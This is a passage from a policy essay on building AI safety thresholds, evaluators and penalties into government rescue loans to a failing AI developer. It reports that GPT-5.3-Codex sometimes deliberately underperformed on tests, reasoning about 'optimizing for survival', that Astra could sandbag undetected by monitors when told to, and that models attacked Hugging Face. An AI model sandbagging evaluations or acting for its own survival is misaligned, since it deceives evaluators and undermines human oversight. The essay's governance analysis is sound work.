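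This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is debatable whether it shows the ability in "many" systems. OpenAI published detailed results for a browser and an operating system, and inferred that the ability extended to others. The inference seems reasonable, since a model that can break those two could probably break much else. But a borrower with a large loan could have accepted every result and still denied that Astra was Critical.

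OpenAI made the finding itself. Under its framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a finding. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing, but it did not make its finding depend on their agreement.

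The dates would matter under a covenant. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical, so that duty probably applied from 7 August. The instruction to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards applies only once a model reaches the threshold. A lender could argue that "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the halt, and OpenAI could reply that it had made no finding until 1 September. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and continued some of the rest. That would have been a breach on the lender's reading, but more than the contract required on OpenAI's.

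A lender that waited for the firm finding would also have had only two days to examine the safeguards before the release. To have more time, it would have needed to start on 7 August, while OpenAI was still gathering evidence and planning to extend its framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Six months earlier, OpenAI had answered two questions about a single model by using opposite burdens of proof.

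OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had reached the High cyber threshold. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, and OpenAI considered good results on all of them necessary but not sufficient for High. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sam Altman announced that the model "hits 'high'", while the company wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, according to Fortune (2026). A contract should treat all of these statements as the same finding.

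The other question was whether OpenAI then had to apply further safeguards against a model misbehaving on its own. The Midas Project alleged that it did have to, and that it had failed to do so. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that these safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification it had published with the model.

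The framework's text favours the Midas Project, though not decisively. In the framework's table of thresholds, "in conjunction with" appears in the column that explains the risk. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a requirement should go no further than the risk it addresses. Each side could also cite a second table, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, but does so in the row about long-range autonomy.

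OpenAI could also have made a better argument. An appendix to the framework lets the company satisfy this kind of requirement by showing that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. On that reading, the framework did require safeguards, but good evidence of low autonomy would have satisfied that requirement.

The evidence was mixed. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, a result its internal experts confirmed, but it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker model already led the public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In its system card, OpenAI said the results of one cyber test suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the long, multi-stage scenarios that Irregular, an outside security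 lab, gave it.

OpenAI applied the safeguards when it was in doubt about cyber ability but left them out when it was in doubt about autonomy. For cyber ability, it asked whether it could rule the ability out. If it had asked the same question about autonomy, the answer would have been much less reassuring. The framework does not specify which question to ask, although the choice largely determined whether OpenAI applied the safeguards.

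The same safeguard became an issue again in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and safety experts questioned whether the company had complied with it, according to Fortune (2026). A contract can't prevent disagreements over wording, but it can require the borrower to raise them before a release. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model, too late for outsiders to object.

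### Why more testing may not settle the matter

An obvious answer to vague wording is to run better tests. Better tests would help, but several problems would remain.

A test can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what a perfect score requires, so Astra's perfect score established only a minimum level of ability. OpenAI had already stopped reporting results for the two easier levels of its hacking exercises because models had improved so much, and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on the remaining level.

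Tests of the same subject can also give conflicting results. In the system card's biology tests, every model compared beat the median expert's 22.1% on questions about virology experiments, but every model fell short of the median expert's 42% on questions about faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for biology anyway. A borrower could have reported only the second test and concluded that its model was less able than a scientist.

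The score also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking had refused or sidestepped 30% of the questions in one biology test, which made it look weaker than it was. The company therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one of its cyber tests, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a tester that stopped after four would probably report a lower score. Under OpenAI's framework, any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A company short of money would save by testing less thoroughly, both on the tests and on any safeguards that a higher score would have required.

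Models might also deliberately underperform on tests. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on science questions. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI reported that Astra, when instructed to underperform in a test, could do so without its monitors noticing, though nobody has shown that Astra does this unprompted. Given these results, a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a high one.

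Finally, the tests keep changing. OpenAI added new scenarios to its cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with each of several releases. In another test, it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical trouble. This is normal in research, but a contract that names a test and a passing score needs a rule for when the test changes or part of it can't be run.

Outside evaluators face the same difficulties. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, and in November 2026 it reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Its main measure is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. In early 2025 METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and by November 2026 it put the figure at about 3.6 months. By that measure, progress is now nearly twice as fast as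 in most of Anthropic's baseline years, which is roughly what Anthropic's threshold describes. But the measure covers mostly software, and it cannot show whether the acceleration came from AI or from more computing power and staff. Officials could therefore cite it as evidence that the threshold has been crossed, or use these limits to dismiss it.

### Chrysler's 40 miles per gallon

The 2009 rescue of Chrysler included a technical threshold, and the parties wrote down how to measure it. Fiat received 20% of the reorganised company without paying cash, and Chrysler's operating agreement let Fiat earn three more stakes of 5% each by meeting targets. One target was to build a car in the United States, using Fiat technology, with a combined fuel economy of at least 40 miles per gallon.

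The agreement specified the "unadjusted" fuel economy figure, which comes directly from two laboratory driving cycles and which regulators use to check carmakers against fleet-wide standards. The number on a new car's window sticker is lower because the government adjusts it to reflect real driving. In January 2012 Chrysler announced that it had met the target with the Dodge Dart, and Fiat's stake rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. The Dart's stickers showed combined figures in the low thirties at best. If the agreement had referred only to "40 miles per gallon", a buyer reading the sticker would have concluded that Chrysler had missed the target by a wide margin.

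One word therefore decided who owned 5% of a car company, and it caused little trouble because the parties had agreed on it in advance and could rely on an established government test. No such test exists for "many hardened" systems. Fiat also had good reason to produce the evidence because it wanted to show that Chrysler had crossed its threshold, whereas an AI developer that would face new burdens after crossing a threshold would prefer that the evidence did not exist.

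### Writing the test into the contract

The drafter can't remove the need for judgement from these thresholds, but can specify when somebody must decide, on what evidence, and what happens until they do.

A **proxy trigger** is a measurable event that starts the process without proving that the threshold has been crossed. Developers already use them internally. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. For one set of questions about laboratory mistakes, the threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before the critical level. Version 3.1 of its framework lets the company raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. A lender could fix the trigger in the contract and let the borrower argue afterwards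 about what the result means.

The borrower could train its models to avoid setting off any published trigger, and most published triggers will be out of date within a year. The contract should therefore include triggers that are harder to manipulate, such as a model's intrusion into an outside system or a jump in the borrower's use of AI for research. The lender could also supply new questions for each round of testing.

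**Burden of proof.** The contract can require the borrower to show that a threshold has not been crossed, so that the borrower loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic accepted this burden voluntarily in version 2.0 of its policy, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The same reasoning applies to a contract, because a duty to make a convincing case does not go out of date when a test does. The duty also gives the borrower a reason to build better tests, since it can't make the case without them.

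OpenAI applied a "cannot rule out" standard to GPT-5.3-Codex and again in August to Astra. Google DeepMind uses the same phrase to define a level at which a model might undermine human control. Taken literally, every model would meet this standard, because no one can rule out an ability completely. The standard needs a list of the evidence that would be enough to rule the ability out, or a rough probability.

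A borrower could keep gathering evidence indefinitely, and "we are still testing" is usually true. The contract therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if it is missed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticises OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law on this point. Under the proposal, a government body would have to test each leading model before release but could not block one, and a developer could release its model if the testers ran out of time. Khan argues that the rule would therefore bind developers only as far as the agency had the staff to keep up. A rescue contract can instead bar release if testing is unfinished by the deadline.

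An invented clause combines these tools:

> If a model reaches a trigger in Schedule 4, the Borrower shall notify the Lender within 2 days and deliver a threshold finding within 21 days. Until then, the Borrower shall apply the interim safeguards in Schedule 5. The finding shall be that the model has crossed the threshold, may have crossed it, or has not crossed it. The Borrower may make the last of these findings only if it produces the evidence listed in Schedule 4. If the Borrower does not deliver a finding in time, the model shall be treated as having crossed the threshold.

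If the trigger was the result that led to the 7 August announcement, this clause would have required OpenAI to deliver a finding on Astra by 27 August. OpenAI made its finding five days later. Missing the deadline would not have been a disaster, because the default would have been the same conclusion that OpenAI reached.

The alternative, postponing the definitions, has a poor record. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

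### How sure the lender needs to be

"May have crossed" can mean anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty. A simple calculation helps to decide how much suspicion should be enough. It resembles a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for deciding when a failure to take precautions is negligent.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the average harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *c* the cost of the safeguards, which must be paid whether or not the model is dangerous.

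1. Without the safeguards, the expected extra harm is *p* × *L*.
2. With them, the cost is *c*.
3. The safeguards are worth requiring if *p* × *L* > *c*.
4. Dividing both sides by *L* gives *p* > *c*/*L*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a cyberattack that OpenAI calls severe would cost $200 billion, the low end of its definition. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of such an attack if a model past the threshold runs without the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent 80% of that risk. Then *L* is $200 billion × 0.05 × 0.8, or $8 billion.

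| Measure | Cost (*c*) | Require it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra filters and monitoring | $80 million | 1% |
| One month's delay to a release | $400 million | 5% |
| Six-month halt to development | $4 billion | 50% |

The table uses the same *L* for each measure to keep the arithmetic simple. In practice a halt might prevent more harm than a filter, which would lower the halt's figure. But if effective filters are already in place, only $2 billion of the original $10 billion risk is left for a halt to prevent. That is less than the halt costs, so it would not be worth requiring even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold. A halt makes most sense when nobody knows whether the other safeguards work.

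A contract should set different standards of proof for different measures. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for filters, which impose a small burden compared with the harm, but it is too low a standard for a long halt. OpenAI's conduct in August roughly fits this pattern, since it tightened security and paused some work on suspicion alone. The standards should account for the burden on the public as well as on the company. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems.

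The calculation also shows why a failing company would set its own threshold too high. It bears all of *c*, but it can't lose more than it has left in a disaster. Suppose the borrower in the example would lose at most $20 billion of the $200 billion, with victims and taxpayers bearing the rest. Its own share of *L* would then be $20 billion × 0.05 × 0.8, or $800 million, and it would delay the release only if *p* were above 50%, while the public would want the delay at 5%.

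The weak point is *L*. If *L* were $80 billion, the month's delay would be worth requiring once *p* reached 0.5%, but if it were $800 million, *p* would have to reach 50%. Reasonable experts could disagree by that much. *p* is also a judgement, because test scores don't convert into probabilities. The formula also puts a monetary value on deaths, which many people would reject for a catastrophe. It is still useful because the reviewer must write down three estimates that someone else can challenge.

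### The reward for not declaring

The most serious objection to binding thresholds is that they discourage honesty. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic raised this objection to its own policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one, which could have misled the public about the risk. Anthropic responded by loosening the link between the threshold and those measures. A covenant would restore the link and add the risk of default.

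The objection is plausible, but Astra is some evidence against it. OpenAI declared the model Critical even though that brought delays and embarrassing questions. But OpenAI was a strong company at the time, the delay lasted weeks, and the label also advertised the model's capabilities. A company that needed to release its model before the next payday might have decided that two well-protected programs were not "many".

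A lender can reduce a borrower's incentive to stay silent. Under the default in the sample clause, a borrower that reports nothing has the same duties as one that reports a crossing, so it gains nothing by not testing. It could still slant the evidence in its favour, but graduated duties help with this. If a finding of "may have crossed" requires only filters and monitoring, staff can admit doubt without stopping the company's main project.

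The contract should also make concealing a crossing a breach, but never the crossing itself. Penalties alone may not deter concealment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hiding a crossing saves the borrower $400 million and that the lender has a 10% chance of discovering it. The penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to remove the incentive, which is more than a rescued company could pay. If inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering it, a penalty of just over $800 million would be enough. Giving inspectors access to test results and to the Safety Advisory Group's records of its reasoning would therefore deter concealment more effectively than a bigger fine.

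A lender could instead reward the borrower for declaring a crossing, much as the Chrysler agreement gave Fiat shares when Chrysler reached the target. The lender could release extra money, limited to the actual cost of the new safeguards, and extend the borrower's other deadlines by the length of any delay. The borrower would still lose sales while it waited, but its safety staff could tell the chief executive that declaring the crossing would bring in money.

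Rewards and low standards of proof create the opposite risk, that the borrower declares every model. OpenAI already treated its GPT-5 models as High for biology as a precaution. If every model "may have crossed", the lender can no longer tell from the findings which one to worry about. The borrower should therefore have to give its estimate of *p* with each finding, along with the evidence that would change its mind. Estimates of 2% for one model and 60% for the next would help the lender, even if neither was exact.

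## Who judges compliance, and what follows a breach

A borrower and its lender will eventually disagree about whether the borrower has kept its promises. The disagreement may be simple, such as whether a report arrived on time, or technical, such as whether a new filter protects as well as the old one. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about both a technical question, the model's autonomy, and a legal one, the meaning of "in conjunction with". The rescue terms should name the judge in advance, since a borrower that already has the money has little reason to accept a strict one.

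### The possible judges

The table compares seven candidates as they stand now, before a contract gives any of them extra access or power.

| Judge | Access to information | Competence | Independence | Speed | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own committee | Complete | High | Very low | Days | None over the company's leaders |
| CAISI | Whatever the company agrees to share | High in testing, unproven in judging promises | Fair, but part of the Commerce Department | Weeks | None of its own |
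| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Growing | High | Months | Fines and limits on a model, under EU law only |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever its contract allows | High | Depends on who pays and who can end the work | Weeks to months | None |
| Standing expert panel | Whatever the contract allows | High if well chosen | High if members have fixed terms | Days to weeks | Whatever the contract gives it |
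| Arbitrator | What the parties submit or must hand over | Depends on the person | High | Months | A binding award |
| Court | Can compel documents and testimony | Low without expert witnesses | High | Years, or weeks for an urgent order | Full |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example of the first row. Its members are OpenAI leaders from several departments, and they see test results within days. They also approve the company's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. But OpenAI's leadership can reject their advice, subject to oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee. A group like this should still make the first finding, because nobody else can do it as quickly. The contract could require it to send its recommendation to the lender on the same day as to the chief executive, so that the lender would know if the chief executive overruled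 it.

CAISI can test a model well, but only if the developer cooperates. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute as voluntary. The EU's AI Office has more power. Under the AI Act it can test a model itself, ask for source code, and call on a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and providers that refuse can be fined. It could not enforce the terms of an American loan, though it might have a role in a European rescue. The European Commission normally has to approve state aid to a failing company, and it often attaches conditions and has an independent trustee monitor them.

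Large construction projects often use a standing panel to settle disputes. Under the international contracts published by FIDIC, the engineers' federation, the client and the builder appoint a board of one or three experts at the start. The board visits the site and normally has 84 days to decide a dispute. Both sides must follow its decision at once, even if one of them later takes the matter to arbitration. That rule would suit a safety covenant, because the borrower could not keep a dangerous model on sale while it contested the decision. The deadline would have to be shorter, because OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability.

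A standing panel seems best placed to judge technical questions, provided that neither side can remove a member after an unwelcome decision. The government and the borrower could each choose one member, and those two could choose a third. The contract could set aside the panel's fees on the day of signing, so that a borrower short of cash could not stop funding it. The panel would still depend on others for its information.

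### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also cites METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Whoever judges compliance would need to know, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, which testing the model can't reveal.

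The older contracts also restricted what testers could disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces some of the terms. OpenAI offers to pay testers regardless of the results, but they need its written approval before they publish, and whatever they produce using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester bound by those terms could not warn a lender about an unreleased model without OpenAI's permission.

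In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

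A developer can still redact much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say where they affected its findings.

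*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with researchers, though it could decline individual requests. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or three times that earlier pace would not have surprised them.

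That estimate is very close to the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which covers AI that can compress two years of progress into one. A judge ruling on the threshold would therefore have needed the redacted evidence as well as the company's public account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. A lender should have the right to the private version, and the panel should see everything the evaluators see.

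The assessment also took 85 days from first access to publication. A lender could not wait that long for each finding, so the evaluators would have to be inside the company before a dispute began.

OpenAI announced its own scheme a month after Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a limited subject:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls.
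- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

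Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

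Internal models matter most to a lender because they are the next to cross a threshold. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and no outsider can overrule it. Rescue terms could fix both problems by sending the lender the unredacted findings and letting the expert panel settle disputes about access.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also gives the company some control over its employees' evidence. A lender should hear such evidence directly and decide how much to trust it.

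Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics complained that the pilots fall short. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is a fair answer for a voluntary pilot, but a government that was rescuing the company could reasonably insist on more.

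### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and computing credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks this is not enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client could not legally audit it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

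The complaint about authority is the strongest of these, and a contract could address it by making access a condition of the loan, so that the borrower could no longer end that access at will. Social ties are harder to remove, because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked together. A panel that excluded everyone with a friend at a developer probably couldn't do the job. It would be more practical to require disclosure and bar panel members from judging former colleagues or employers. METR also seems willing to embarrass a developer when it has to, since it told readers in its published work how much Anthropic had removed.

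An evaluator can have a financial conflict of interest even when nobody pays for a favourable result. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be excellent, but a firm that might one day sell itself to the borrower should not judge whether the borrower is in default.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because the science of losing control of AI is young and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. This weakens the case for any judge, even a very independent one. It is also a reason to make judges publish their reasoning, so that other experts can challenge it.

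An evaluator without formal power can still have some effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. The pilots appear to leave every decision about training and release with the developer.

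### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that speaking to evaluators can be risky for employees. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals for the Associated Press on 9 October, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about what the three had done.

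The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He added that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

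Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can have a real confidentiality rule and employees can break it while sincerely trying to help an investigator. No court appears to have examined the matter. But an employee of a rescued company who read about it might well give the lender's evaluator only the approved answers.

Existing law gives patchy protection. A federal statute shields employees of government contractors and grant recipients who report certain wrongdoing to listed people, such as members of Congress, inspectors general and the officials who oversee the contract. A nonprofit evaluator is not on that list, and the statute does not clearly cover a company that has only borrowed money. Rescue terms could fill the gap with an invented clause like this one:

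> The Borrower's employees may give the Evaluator any information about the safety of the Borrower's models without prior approval. If the Borrower dismisses or disciplines an employee within 12 months after the employee gives such information, the Borrower shall show the Panel that it had a separate reason.

The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and the company could still punish an employee who sent the same material to a rival or a newspaper.

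### Expert determination and arbitration

In expert determination, the parties to a contract agree to accept a named expert's answer to a specified technical question. Companies often use it in acquisitions when they disagree about the value of the acquired company's inventory and unpaid bills on the day of the sale. Each side sends its figures to an independent accountant, who usually answers within weeks.

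An arbitrator, like a private judge, hears evidence and argument from both sides, can decide legal questions, and issues an award. Courts enforce the award under arbitration statutes and, in most countries, under the 1958 New York Convention. An expert can investigate personally, need not hold a hearing, and answers only the question the contract assigns. Contracts usually make the expert's answer final unless there was fraud or an obvious mistake, but if the loser ignores it, the winner has to sue for breach of contract.

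Giving an expert a narrow role can prevent the expert from deciding a large dispute. In 2015 Westinghouse agreed to buy a nuclear construction business from Chicago Bridge & Iron, and the contract let an independent auditor settle disputes over the final price as "an expert and not as an arbitrator". Westinghouse then claimed more than $2 billion, mostly by arguing that the seller's long-standing accounting was wrong. In 2017 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the auditor could not decide that argument, because the auditor's job was to adjust for changes up to the sale.

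A safety panel could run into the same problem. An expert could decide whether Astra, without help, had built working attacks on a browser, but the borrower could argue that the meaning of "many" in "many hardened" systems was a legal question for a court. The contract should therefore give the panel the power to decide how undefined technical words apply to the evidence, and leave only the remaining questions of law to a judge.

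A dispute might then go like this:

1. The evaluator reports that the borrower has switched off monitoring for one of its internal models.
2. Within two days the borrower replies that a cheaper system protects equally well. It switches the old monitoring back on until the panel decides.
3. The panel examines both systems, speaks to the staff who run them, and gives a written answer within 14 days.
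4. The borrower follows the answer. It can ask a court to rule that the panel exceeded its powers, but it must comply in the meantime.
5. If the panel finds a breach, the government chooses among the remedies in the contract.

Federal law allows American agencies to arbitrate, but they may not require anyone to accept arbitration as a condition of a contract or benefit. Expert determination might avoid this rule, though a court could decide that a particular panel was in fact conducting arbitration. A rescue act could remove the doubt by expressly authorising the panel.

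### Certification and the False Claims Act

Evaluators can't watch everything, so lenders also require an officer of the company to certify, in a signed statement, that it has kept its promises. In 2009 Congress likewise required the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies that had received bank rescue money to certify in writing that their companies had followed the limits on pay.

A false certificate can cost a developer much more than an ordinary breach. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly, which includes with reckless disregard for the truth, makes a false claim for federal money or a false statement material to one. The Supreme Court applied it to a loan application in 1968. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each claim. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.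 A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that such suits are unconstitutional, but other courts have disagreed.

The US Justice Department has used the act against companies that misstated their cybersecurity, including under the Pentagon standard that the government froze at Revision 2:

- Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million over allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance. Its former head of cybersecurity had brought the case in 2015 and received $2.61 million.
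- MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a security score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company did not correct its report until almost a year afterwards, when it had already received a subpoena.
- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million over security on an internal system that Raytheon had used for 29 Pentagon contracts.

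MORSECORP's case is the closest match for an AI developer, because the company graded itself against a technical standard and kept a favorable grade after an outsider had contradicted it. But the settlements are small for a company that needs billions, and Aerojet's case took seven years. Rewards for insiders who report breaches may deter more than the settlements do.

The main legal limit comes from *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, a 2016 Supreme Court decision. A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents alleged that the clinic had billed the public insurer without disclosing that its staff lacked the required qualifications and supervision. The Court accepted that such a half-truth can be a false claim, but only if it is material, meaning likely to affect the government's decision to pay. Labelling a rule a condition of payment helps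 to show materiality but does not settle the question. If the government knew that the company was breaking the rule and paid in full anyway, that is "very strong evidence" that the rule was not material.

This makes leniency risky in a way that officials may not notice. Suppose the Treasury learned that a borrower had skipped the tests required before internal use, and released the next instalment without comment. The borrower could cite that payment years later in a case about a much worse breach. Officials who want to overlook a breach should therefore do so in writing, for that breach only, and explain why they would normally have withheld the money.

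Vague thresholds cause another difficulty, since a company can hardly lie about whether a model meets a standard that nobody can define. The Supreme Court helped in 2023, when it held that what a company actually believed matters more than whether its lawyers can later produce a reasonable reading. If internal messages showed that staff thought a model had crossed the threshold, the company could not escape by pointing out that "many" is ambiguous. Still, a certificate about facts would be easier to enforce:

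> The undersigned certify that the Borrower has run every test in Schedule 4, has given the Lender every result and every written recommendation of its safety committee, and has disclosed every employee objection to a threshold finding.

The borrower should sign one with each request for money, because the act works best when a false statement leads to a payment. After the last instalment, the government would need to show that the company lied to avoid paying something it owed. It also matters who signs, because the act applies to individuals as well as companies, and an executive of a failing company may have more to lose than the company does.

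### Consequences in steps

A contract with only one penalty, immediate repayment, gives the lender nothing proportionate to do about a late report. Most loan agreements therefore have milder remedies. An illustrative ladder for a safety covenant might look like this:

| Step | Typical breach | What happens | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction period | A risk assessment arrives late | 10 days to put it right | Useless if the harm cannot be undone |
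| Halt to further payments | The borrower drops a safeguard or skips a test | No new money until the panel confirms the repair | Works only while money remains unpaid |
| Higher interest | The borrower repeats a breach, or releases a model too early | Two percentage points more until it complies | A failing company may be unable to pay |
| Default | The borrower conceals a crossing or defies the panel | The lender may demand the whole loan back | May destroy the company and the lender's money |

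The correction period needs the most care. A bank can give a borrower 30 days to bring its debts back under a limit because little happens in that time. A model that helps people break into computer networks can cause harm in an afternoon, and a company can't recall stolen model weights. The developer should therefore have to make the situation safe at once, for example by withdrawing the model or restoring the old filter, and use the correction period only to repair the underlying fault.

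Stopping payments is probably the most useful remedy, because it requires no lawsuit and puts immediate pressure on a company that needs the next instalment to pay its staff. But the same money may also fund the security team. The lender could keep a separate account that covers only safety and security work and stays available when other payments stop.

Higher interest can be a weak penalty for a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has borrowed $5 billion and would earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model a month early. Two extra percentage points would cost it $100 million a year, so it would still be ahead after three years. Rescuers also tend to reduce interest when a company struggles. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve charged the insurer AIG 8.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and within two months it had cut the margin to three.

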